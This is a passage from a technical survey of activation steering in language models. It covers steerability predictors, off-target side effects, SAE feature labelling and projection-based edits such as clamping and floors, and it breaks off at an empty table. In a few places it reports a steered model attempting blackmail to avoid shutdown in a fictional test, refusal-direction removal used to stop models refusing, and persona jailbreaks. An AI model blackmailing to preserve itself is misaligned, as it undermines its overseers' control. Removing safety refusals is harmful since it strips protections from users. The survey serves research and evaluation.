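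Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Braun's failure rates come from that model alone. The nearest thing to a replication on newer models is by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

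SNR = |s|² / (total variance with trait + total variance without)

The correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation for directional agreement was nearly as strong, at 0.63 to 0.82. Pooled across the models, the correlation for SNR was still 0.74 after differences between datasets were removed, and also after differences between layers were removed.

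Part of this correlation may come from how steerability is defined. The slope is measured per unit of k, and a longer s gives a bigger push for the same k. Disagreement between the differences shortens s, which weakens the push and flattens the slope regardless of the quality of the direction. SNR also has the squared length of s in its numerator. The share of anti-steerable inputs is a better test because, for small pushes, changing the length of s doesn't change the sign of the effect. Braun found that agreement also predicted this share, but Bhattarai and Alhanai did not report it.

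They ran a simulation that suggests another interpretation of the predictors. They built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus other features acting as noise, then computed s as usual. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely s matched the true direction. A low SNR could therefore mean that a good direction exists but the difference in means has missed it. The simulation assumes that every feature has one true direction, so it can't show whether real behaviours have one.

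A shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain these failures. For most datasets, Braun's vectors from 150 training pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500. But if the trait regularly occurs with something else in the training data, more of the same data won't separate them.

A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model also seems likely to be hard to steer in another. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 in steerability between their Llama and Qwen models, and strong correlations with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B too. We can't tell from these correlations whether a third of inputs would still move the wrong way in a current model.

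### Which behaviours respond to steering?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on free text instead of multiple choice. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The average was 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, 67.1 for stock characters such as pirates, and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie. Among the formatting behaviours, double spacing worked well, but capital letters often didn't.

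Their explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play Marie Curie convincingly. The model clearly contained that knowledge, since simply instructing it to play her scored far higher, so it would be more exact to say that adding one vector fails to bring the knowledge out. The scores also measure the final level of a trait, not the change due to steering. A chat model is already agreeable, so a high score for agreeableness may have little to do with the vector.

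Bas and Novak found no relationship between class separation and steering success, with a correlation of −0.045. Their measurements differ from Braun's, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Bas and Novak used the size of the gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread, and compared it with the final trait level. Their paper also describes the gap inconsistently, as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another. The result is a good reason not to judge a vector by its length, but it is weak evidence against d′ or directional agreement.

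Other studies also found that narrow surface features are hard to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* got its most reliable results with traits that affect the structure and style of a whole text, and its worst with styles that are unconventional or appear only in particular places. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 concepts and had about half as much success with features like emojis or upper case as with discourse habits, personas and topics.

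### Failure in free text

The study by Fan and colleagues is the largest of these, with 1.4 million steered replies from three small models: Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They tested every concept on 50 everyday prompts at dozens of steering strengths, and another model sorted the replies into three groups. A reply was a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept, under-steered if the concept was missing, and over-steered if it no longer made sense as an answer. They left out cases where the unsteered reply already showed the concept.

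With difference-in-means vectors, the success rate was 19% for Qwen, 22% for Gemma and 16% for Llama. These rates average over all the strengths tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so someone who tuned the strength would do better. Tuning has limits, though, because some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, and the range that worked differed substantially between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. The rates also aren't comparable with the anti-steerable shares, because the three labels don't include one for replies that move in the opposite direction, which would presumably count as under-steered.

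*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failures by their geometry, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely next token wasn't the target. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activations had a negative projection on the steering direction. These prompts resemble token A in the politeness example, which needed the biggest push. In another 10% to 35% of failures, the measurements looked like those of successes, and the target ranked second to fifth among the most likely tokens. A slightly stronger push might have been enough for these prompts.

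In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Raising the multiplier to 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, which a multiple-choice score would count as an improvement, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) examined that drawback on the practical task of summarising chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors to steer 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. At moderate strengths, steering controlled all of these properties except toxicity, which the models had learned to avoid in safety training. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the average sentiment score of news summaries rose from −0.08 to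 0.20 at a multiplier of 1 and to 0.79 at 2.

At steering strengths above 2, quality fell substantially in all the models. The summaries first began to include invented facts that suited the steering. Steering for positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that weren't in the source, and steering for negative sentiment added grim details. At still higher strengths, the text turned into repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are harder to notice than the repetition because the text still reads well. They were more common with sentiment than with readability, perhaps because a model can simplify its wording without changing what happened, whereas a cheerful summary of a grim article is hard to write truthfully.

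Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, so failure rates from models with a few billion parameters may not apply to much bigger ones. But the study reports averages over articles, so it doesn't show how many individual summaries failed or whether larger models have fewer anti-steerable inputs.

The evidence is also limited by how researchers extract the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists three common sources of activations (the prompt alone, the answer alone, or both) and two ways to read them (at the last token, or averaged over all tokens). The multiple-choice studies by Tan, Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai all read a single token position. Their failure rates and correlations may not apply to vectors averaged over whole replies, which are common in work on style and personas.

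Some failures can be predicted before the model finishes its reply. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a full reply would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Its input was the differences between steered and unsteered activations during the first few generated tokens. On concepts not seen in training, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged about 0.7 across the three outcomes. They used these predictions to find a suitable strength without generating and judging a full reply for every candidate strength.

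## Does steering with a feature change only what the feature is about?

A steering vector can produce its intended behaviour and still change others. These off-target effects have two causes that are easy to confuse. The vector may point in the wrong direction and carry something besides the intended feature. Or the direction may be right but applied too crudely, as when fixed addition pushes the activation of an already polite token further towards politeness.

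Suppose the vector v in the politeness example is really a mixture of politeness and agreement with the user:

v = 0.8 × (politeness direction) + 0.6 × (agreement direction)

The politeness and agreement directions each have length 1 and are at right angles. Adding 6 along v moves every token by 4.8 towards politeness and 3.6 towards agreement. A gate that skips token C, because it is already polite enough, also prevents the unwanted shift towards agreement there. But A and B still get 0.75 units of agreement with each unit of politeness, at any strength. A gate or a schedule controls only where and how strongly v is added, so correcting the direction itself requires a better vector.

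Reversing the steering can help to separate the two. Let q be the direction that raises some other behaviour's score fastest. Allowing for the general damage that grows with a², a moderate push changes that score by roughly

a × (q · v) − c × a²

The first term, from the overlap between v and q, changes sign when a does, but the second doesn't. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models and found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests they came from overlap.

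### Twenty-nine features of Claude 3 Sonnet

A 2024 Anthropic study was the first large quantitative test of off-target effects. Its researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 SAE features, most of them related to social bias or political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. A test of biomedical questions gave similar results.

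Within the usable range, they measured social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of stereotype, and political views with questions about abortion and immigration. Some of the changes, apparently in percentage points, were:

| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
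| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |

The gender feature raised age bias more than it raised gender bias, although it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The increase in gender bias may also surprise someone who expected awareness of bias to reduce it. The anti-abortion feature moved answers about abortion in the direction its label suggests, but it also moved answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did.

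The label "immigration" partly explains that last comparison. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) describes this feature as firing on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is much narrower than a general view of immigration.

The appendix also shows that prompts have off-target effects. Telling the model to hold a particular view on abortion, without mentioning immigration, produced anti-immigration answers 16% to 51% of the time, depending on the view. Prompts about immigration had a larger effect on these answers, with a range of 4% to 55%. The model seems to link the two topics, perhaps because opinions on them often go together in its training text, and a cleaner vector might not remove that link.

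Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because steering towards neutrality helps on BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer but hurts on questions that do.

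Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that stable MMLU scores in the usable range might only mean that a feature has little effect at those strengths. That can't be true of all 29 features, given the 50-point shift on abortion, but it may well be true of the immigration feature. Durmus also gives an example in free text, which MMLU doesn't test. The model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. With the gender feature at 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about men in elementary teaching.

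### What a feature fires on and what it causes

Anthropic's researchers chose these features by looking at the texts that activate them. Those texts show what the SAE's encoder responds to, but steering uses the decoder vector. SAE training does not measure how adding that vector on its own affects later layers.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. For each feature they applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the decoder vector, skipping the layers in between, and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. Arad and colleagues then defined two scores:

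- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list.
- The output score is the increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability for the best-ranked token on the list, when the feature is strongly amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero, and few scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 fired on forms of the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 but a high output score, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence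 about a girl's hair.

On AxBench, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against AxBench's published scores, which were already lower than the scores of their own unfiltered features. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07. The output score also relies on a list of words, so it probably works better for a feature about hair than for one about deception.

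Even a feature that affects the output may do so only on certain prompts. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features for "green" from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fire on the same token when the prompt asks for the colour of grass, fire on similar texts, and favour "green" tokens in the output. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other changed nothing.

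The two features had different effects because they feed into different later features. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the six-digit codes that represent colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Its label was accurate, but the answer to the first question didn't depend on its output.

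To test whether such connections help in general, Goel and colleagues built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and they scored its ranking by

normalised rank = (position of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect score is 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.446 when also given the output tokens each feature favours, so the usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Adding the downstream connections as well lowered the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable, and the test covered only ten groups.

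The same approach worked for features related to desperation. Several looked alike, but only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation instead of discussing it. Adding that feature, but not any of the others, made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a fictional scenario where doing so could prevent its shutdown.

Sometimes the label itself is wrong. Ronge and colleagues studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B whose feature descriptions were written by another language model. A layer-29 feature described as "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature both fires on and affects a piece of a word. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly about climate change was active on more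 than 96% of tokens.

A feature with a correct label may still not be useful for steering. The researchers found more than 150 features in Llama whose descriptions mention coffee, and three with exactly the same description had different effects. One at layer 18 worked well, changing the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the study shows that such mistakes are easy to find but doesn't measure how common they are.

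### Which SAE features steer easily?

The decoder vectors give some information about a feature before anyone steers with it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected refusal-related features and looked for the smallest steering strength at which each one raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's *neighbour density*, the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and that vector's 50 nearest neighbours.

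In the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, features with more features close to them tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between this density and the strength needed was −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, −0.288 in Gemma 2 2B at the same layer, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B there was no correlation among the features that responded. Density could help to rank candidates in some models, but it didn't predict how much strength a feature would need.

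The proposed explanation is that steering with one feature also moves the activations along similar features, its neighbours. If two decoder vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding a times one of them changes the projection on the other by a × c. With a similarity of 0.4, adding 6 times one vector changes the projection on the other by 2.4. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer, so the more aligned neighbours probably helped to produce the refusals. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) fits this explanation, since steering with several similar features together gave better results in its experiments.

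But a feature that steers easily may not steer precisely. If its neighbours concern other behaviours, the same overlap would affect those behaviours too. Khan and colleagues didn't test this and studied only refusal.

### Why one strength means different things at different layers

Khan and colleagues also found that activation length differed between layers, a problem unrelated to choosing the right feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24.

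Activations tend to grow because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a layer adds f to the activation h, the new length satisfies

|h + f|² = |h|² + 2(h · f) + |f|²

When the additions all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the middle term is zero and the total length grows with the square root of their number. Sixteen additions of length 10 give a length of 40. If each addition points partly along h, the middle term is positive and growth is faster. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth with depth for this reason. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that avoids growth by repeatedly rescaling the residual stream to hold its length steady.

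Adding a fixed multiple of a feature has less effect on a longer activation. If the activation starts with no component along v, adding 20 in that direction raises the share along v to 0.26 when the activation's length is 75, but only to 0.11 when it is 188. A strength that works at one layer may therefore do little a few layers later if the activations there are longer, even with an equally good direction.

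Scaling the strength by the typical activation length corrects for this, so the same coefficient adds a longer vector at deeper layers. Khan and colleagues say their coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24 as at layer 22, and they attribute the incoherent text at layer 24 to this difference. But a vector that grows in proportion to the activations stays the same size relative to them, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the incoherence.

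### Side effects across many behaviours

Twenty-nine features and a few benchmarks are too few to show how common off-target effects are. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured them more systematically. They built difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and admitting uncertainty, and added them at every token in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. About 50 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these vectors, another model scored the replies on all 67 behaviours at five steering strengths. The side effect on each untargeted behaviour was the slope of its score against strength.

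Between 33% and 50% of the pairs the researchers tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The median side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, and the researchers used only steering strengths at which the text hadn't broken down. General damage therefore probably doesn't explain most of these effects.

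A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variance. Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable with any vector, because a concise reply has less room for explanation. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the trade-off from the data.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) focused on behaviours that matter for safety. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and then tested them on 18 datasets. They summarised the off-target effects as

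entanglement = √( average over the other datasets of (steered score − original score)² )

The measure squares each change, so improvements count as much as losses. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, were the most vulnerable, with scores worsening by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others. Steering only when a condition was met reduced entanglement in many cases but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if the direction itself causes some of the entanglement. Two of the five methods removed a direction instead of adding one, so the results apply to more than fixed addition.

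Researchers have also found that steering towards harmless goals, such as a particular output style, can weaken safety behaviour such as refusal.

Large losses of quality can come from the direction, the way of applying it, or both. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request into changes to several SAE features. They asked for 14 styles, such as funny or concise, while Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. For comparison, they simply put the same request in the prompt:

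| Model | Method | Style score | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the style. Steering the 8B model to be concise left its accuracy at 61%, but steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 25%. Prompting for the styles didn't lower average accuracy, so the styles themselves can't be the main cause. The fall in coherence suggests that the edits were too strong, at least for the smaller model. But Sprejer and colleagues tested only the settings that Auto Steer chose, so we don't know whether weaker edits would have kept the style without hurting accuracy or coherence.

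Side effects can also grow when the prompts change, even if the intended effect stays about the same. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with difference-in-means vectors on prompts in English and four other languages. The steered concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English. But on a scale from 0 to 2, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

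The effect of steering may also depend on how the model was trained. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The average scores did not show this difference.

### Predicting side effects

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the vectors for other behaviours is a poor predictor of side effects. People often check this similarity before steering and assume that a low value means little interference. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

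Steering towards one behaviour can affect a second behaviour differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. For small pushes, the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is roughly q_j · v_i, and the reverse effect is roughly q_i · v_j. These can differ, but the cosine similarity between the steering vectors v_i and v_j is the same in either order, so it cannot capture the difference.

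Ong and colleagues therefore estimated what happens to the vector on its way through the model. Using ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix M that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer. They also trained a linear probe r_j to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast is

side effect of i on j ∝ (M · v_i) · r_j

The forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time for the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for finding the largest side effects than a simple list of which behaviours usually change most under steering, but making that list requires steering the model many times first.

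## What changes when the edit depends on the feature's current value?

Fixed addition pushes token C, which is already polite, exactly as far as token A, which isn't. An edit can avoid this by reading the projection p first and then choosing how much of v to add. All edits of this kind have the form

h → h + (p′ − p)·v

where p′ is the projection that the token ends up with. As with fixed addition, the remainder r doesn't change, so the edits differ only in the rule that turns p into p′. On the three tokens from the politeness example, the main rules give:

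| Edit | New projection p′ | A (−4) | B (2) | C (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 6 | p + 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Set to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 2p | −8 | 4 | 20 |
| Floor at 6 | 6 if p is below 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Cap at 6 | 6 if p is above 6 | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| Target | 8 if p is below 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Mirror | 6 − p if p is below 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

None of these rules can repair a vector that mixes politeness with another trait, such as agreement.

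### Setting, removing and scaling the projection

Setting the projection to a constant c, usually called clamping, means adding (c − p)·v. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes this as removing the activation's component along the vector and then adding a constant amount back. With c = 8, all three tokens reach the value assumed earlier to be right for a polite reply, so A no longer falls short and C no longer overshoots.

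But some tokens in a polite reply are more polite than others. The projections of "please" and "of" would normally differ, and setting both to 8 removes that difference. Later layers may need it, for example to tell a courteous phrase from a rude one quoted in the reply.

Equal projections don't guarantee equal effects either, because later layers respond to the share, p divided by the length of h. After the edit, A, B and C have similar shares of 0.38, 0.37 and 0.42. But the earlier two tokens with lengths of 100 and 5, which both started with a share of 0.10, would end up with shares of 0.08 and 0.85, so the edit would slightly reduce politeness for the longer one.

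Removing the direction is the special case c = 0. Researchers have used it to stop models from refusing requests. Because the edit is linear, an engineer can build it into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the algebra for a matrix W that writes W·z into the residual stream:

W·z − v (v · W·z) = (W − v vᵀ W)·z

The matrix v vᵀ keeps only the part of a vector along v. The change stops the edited matrix from writing along v, but other layers can still do so. Removing the direction everywhere therefore requires changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, whereas fixed addition at one layer requires only a new bias.

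Removal also works only if a projection of zero means the feature is absent, which may not be true. If neutral text has an average projection of 5 on v, setting the projection to 0 makes neutral text ruder than normal. In that case, neutralising the feature means setting the projection to 5.

Scaling multiplies the projection by a factor k, by adding (k − 1)·p·v. It strengthens or weakens whatever is already there, so tokens that had more of the feature than others still do. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* points out that scaling can't produce a feature that isn't already present, because multiplying zero by k gives zero. Doubling also takes token A's projection from −4 to −8, so an edit meant to make the text politer makes this token less polite. Scaling compounds across layers, so doubling the projection at ten successive layers multiplies the original amount by 1,024.

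Scaling a whole activation multiplies every projection by the same factor, so it can't single out one feature. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) learned one multiplier for each chosen layer and token position, such as for the output of an attention step. They tested it on GPT-2 models with two synthetic tasks. In one, the prompt wrongly calls Paris the capital of Germany and then asks for the capital, and the multipliers have to switch the answer between Berlin and Paris.

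The multipliers did this about as well as learned additive vectors and disturbed unrelated tokens about as little. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, they required 912 learned numbers instead of about 1.46 million. On such simple tasks, it can be enough to change how much existing components contribute. A trait like politeness may be harder, because the model may have no component that would produce it just by being strengthened.

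### Does clamping an SAE feature beat adding it?

Clamping an SAE feature usually means fixing the feature value f, which the encoder computes, and not the projection p:

h → h + (c − f)·d

where d is the feature's decoder vector. On a token where the feature is inactive, f is 0 and the edit adds c·d, exactly as fixed addition would. Most SAE features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so clamping one at a high value is fixed addition almost everywhere. The two differ only where the text already activates the feature, and there clamping adds less.

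Clamping should therefore have most of the costs of fixed addition, and O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found large ones. They listed the features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then picked the one that most reliably increased refusals, and compared clamping it with a system prompt about safety:

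| Measure | No steering | Safety prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal rates were measured on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised to fool the model. With the feature clamped at 12, the model refused nearly all the unsafe prompts but also two thirds of the safe ones. It never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. The clamp held the feature at the same high value on a maths problem as on a request for malware, so there was little reason to expect it to affect only unsafe requests.

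Researchers who compared clamping with adding have reached opposite conclusions, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare the two. AxBench found clamping less effective than adding for Gemma models. But in an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude in Llama 3.1 8B, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge, clamping a layer-15 feature produced more references to the tower than adding it did, with no loss of fluency or relevance.

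One possible reason is that clamping prevents extreme values once the text already mentions the tower, but that would be expected to improve fluency rather than increase the number of references, which is what happened. Another possible reason is that the model activates other features to suppress the concept, and clamping overrides them. This can explain at most part of the effect, because a clamp at layer 15 can't undo suppression in later layers, and steering there affects earlier layers only through the words the model writes.

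The Eiffel Tower result comes from one concept in one model, at a steering strength chosen for adding. AxBench covered many concepts, but with other models and other SAEs. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. For a feature that is off on most tokens, neither method should have a large advantage.

### Floors and activation capping

A floor changes a token only if its projection is below a threshold, and a cap only if it is above one. A floor suits a trait that should never drop below a certain level, and a cap suits one that should never become too strong. How selective they are depends on the threshold. A higher floor changes more tokens, and once it exceeds every token's projection, it has the same effect as setting the projection to a constant.

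The best-known floor has a confusing name. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced *activation capping* to keep models in their usual role of a helpful assistant. They had three models answer questions as themselves and as characters from a list of 275, such as a bard or a ghost. The direction v is the average activation for the ordinary answers minus the average for the answers fully in character. At each chosen layer, the edit is

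h → h − v · min(p − τ, 0)

where τ is the threshold. If p is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If p is below τ, the minimum is negative, and subtracting it raises the projection to exactly τ. With τ at 6, token A would gain 10, B would gain 4 and C would gain nothing, so the edit is a floor in spite of its name. Replacing min with max turns it into a true cap.

A floor suits this problem because models leave the assistant role only in some conversations. The projections stayed in their normal range during help with coding and writing, but drifted out of it when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and the floor mitigated this.

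Lu and colleagues chose τ from the projections of 912,000 responses, some in character and some not. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. The edit helped only when it covered several layers at once, perhaps because later layers can push the projection back down after a single edit. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

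The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that try to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and scores on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (knowledge), GSM8K (maths) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) did not fall overall. The 60% is a relative reduction, so a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still give them to about 32%. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing settings on these same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

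Fixed addition along the same axis also made harmful responses much rarer, so the main argument for the floor is that it leaves ordinary text alone. But it may change ordinary text more than the formula suggests, because Lu and colleagues report that the average ordinary response lies at about the threshold. If so, many ordinary tokens must fall below the threshold and be pushed. The benchmark results would then mean that these pushes are harmless.

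The axis measures distance from the assistant role, not harm. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. A floor pulls both back toward the assistant role and presumably makes the model worse at harmless role-play, which none of the four benchmarks tests.

A threshold also depends on the text used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B's ordinary replies in 31 languages with a threshold calibrated on English. Only the English average was above it. In the other 30 languages, the floor would raise the model's average ordinary state, generally most in the languages with the least text on the web.

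The direction changed with the language too. The cosine similarity between a language's own assistant axis and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89 with each other, so noise alone is unlikely to explain its low similarity to the English one. A lower projection in Swahili doesn't necessarily mean that the model has slipped into another role, but a floor set in English would raise it anyway. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how the floor affects the quality of replies in these languages.

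### Target and mirror edits

A floor moves a token only as far as the edge of the acceptable range. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two edits that move it further in. They trained a classifier to separate, for example, honest replies from dishonest ones, which gave them both a direction v and a boundary m on the projection. Tokens at or above m stay as they are. For tokens below it, the new projections are:

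target: p′ = (average for honest replies) + α × (their standard deviation)

mirror: p′ = p + 2α·(m − p)

With α at 1, the mirror edit reflects the token across the boundary, as in the politeness example, where m is 3.

The two edits differ most visibly near the boundary. Setting the feature to a target of 8 moves a token from 2.9 to 8 but leaves a token at 3.1 unchanged, while the mirror edit moves the token at 2.9 only to 3.1. Far from the boundary, the mirror edit makes larger changes and can reverse the order of the tokens. For example, token A was less polite than token B, but the mirror edit moves A to 10 and B only to 4.

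In practice, the best settings were much stronger than a simple reflection. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 with the mirror edit, which would send token A to 52. With the target edit they used α = 36, or 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. (They computed this standard deviation from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, so the target is less extreme than it sounds.)

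They tested the edits on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Malicious system prompts told the models to hide a mistake they had made, or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and steering had to undo the effect. Another model scored the replies for honesty or compassion from 0 to 100:

| Model and trait | Normal prompt | Malicious prompt | With fixed addition | With target edit | With mirror edit |
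|---|---|---|---|---|---|
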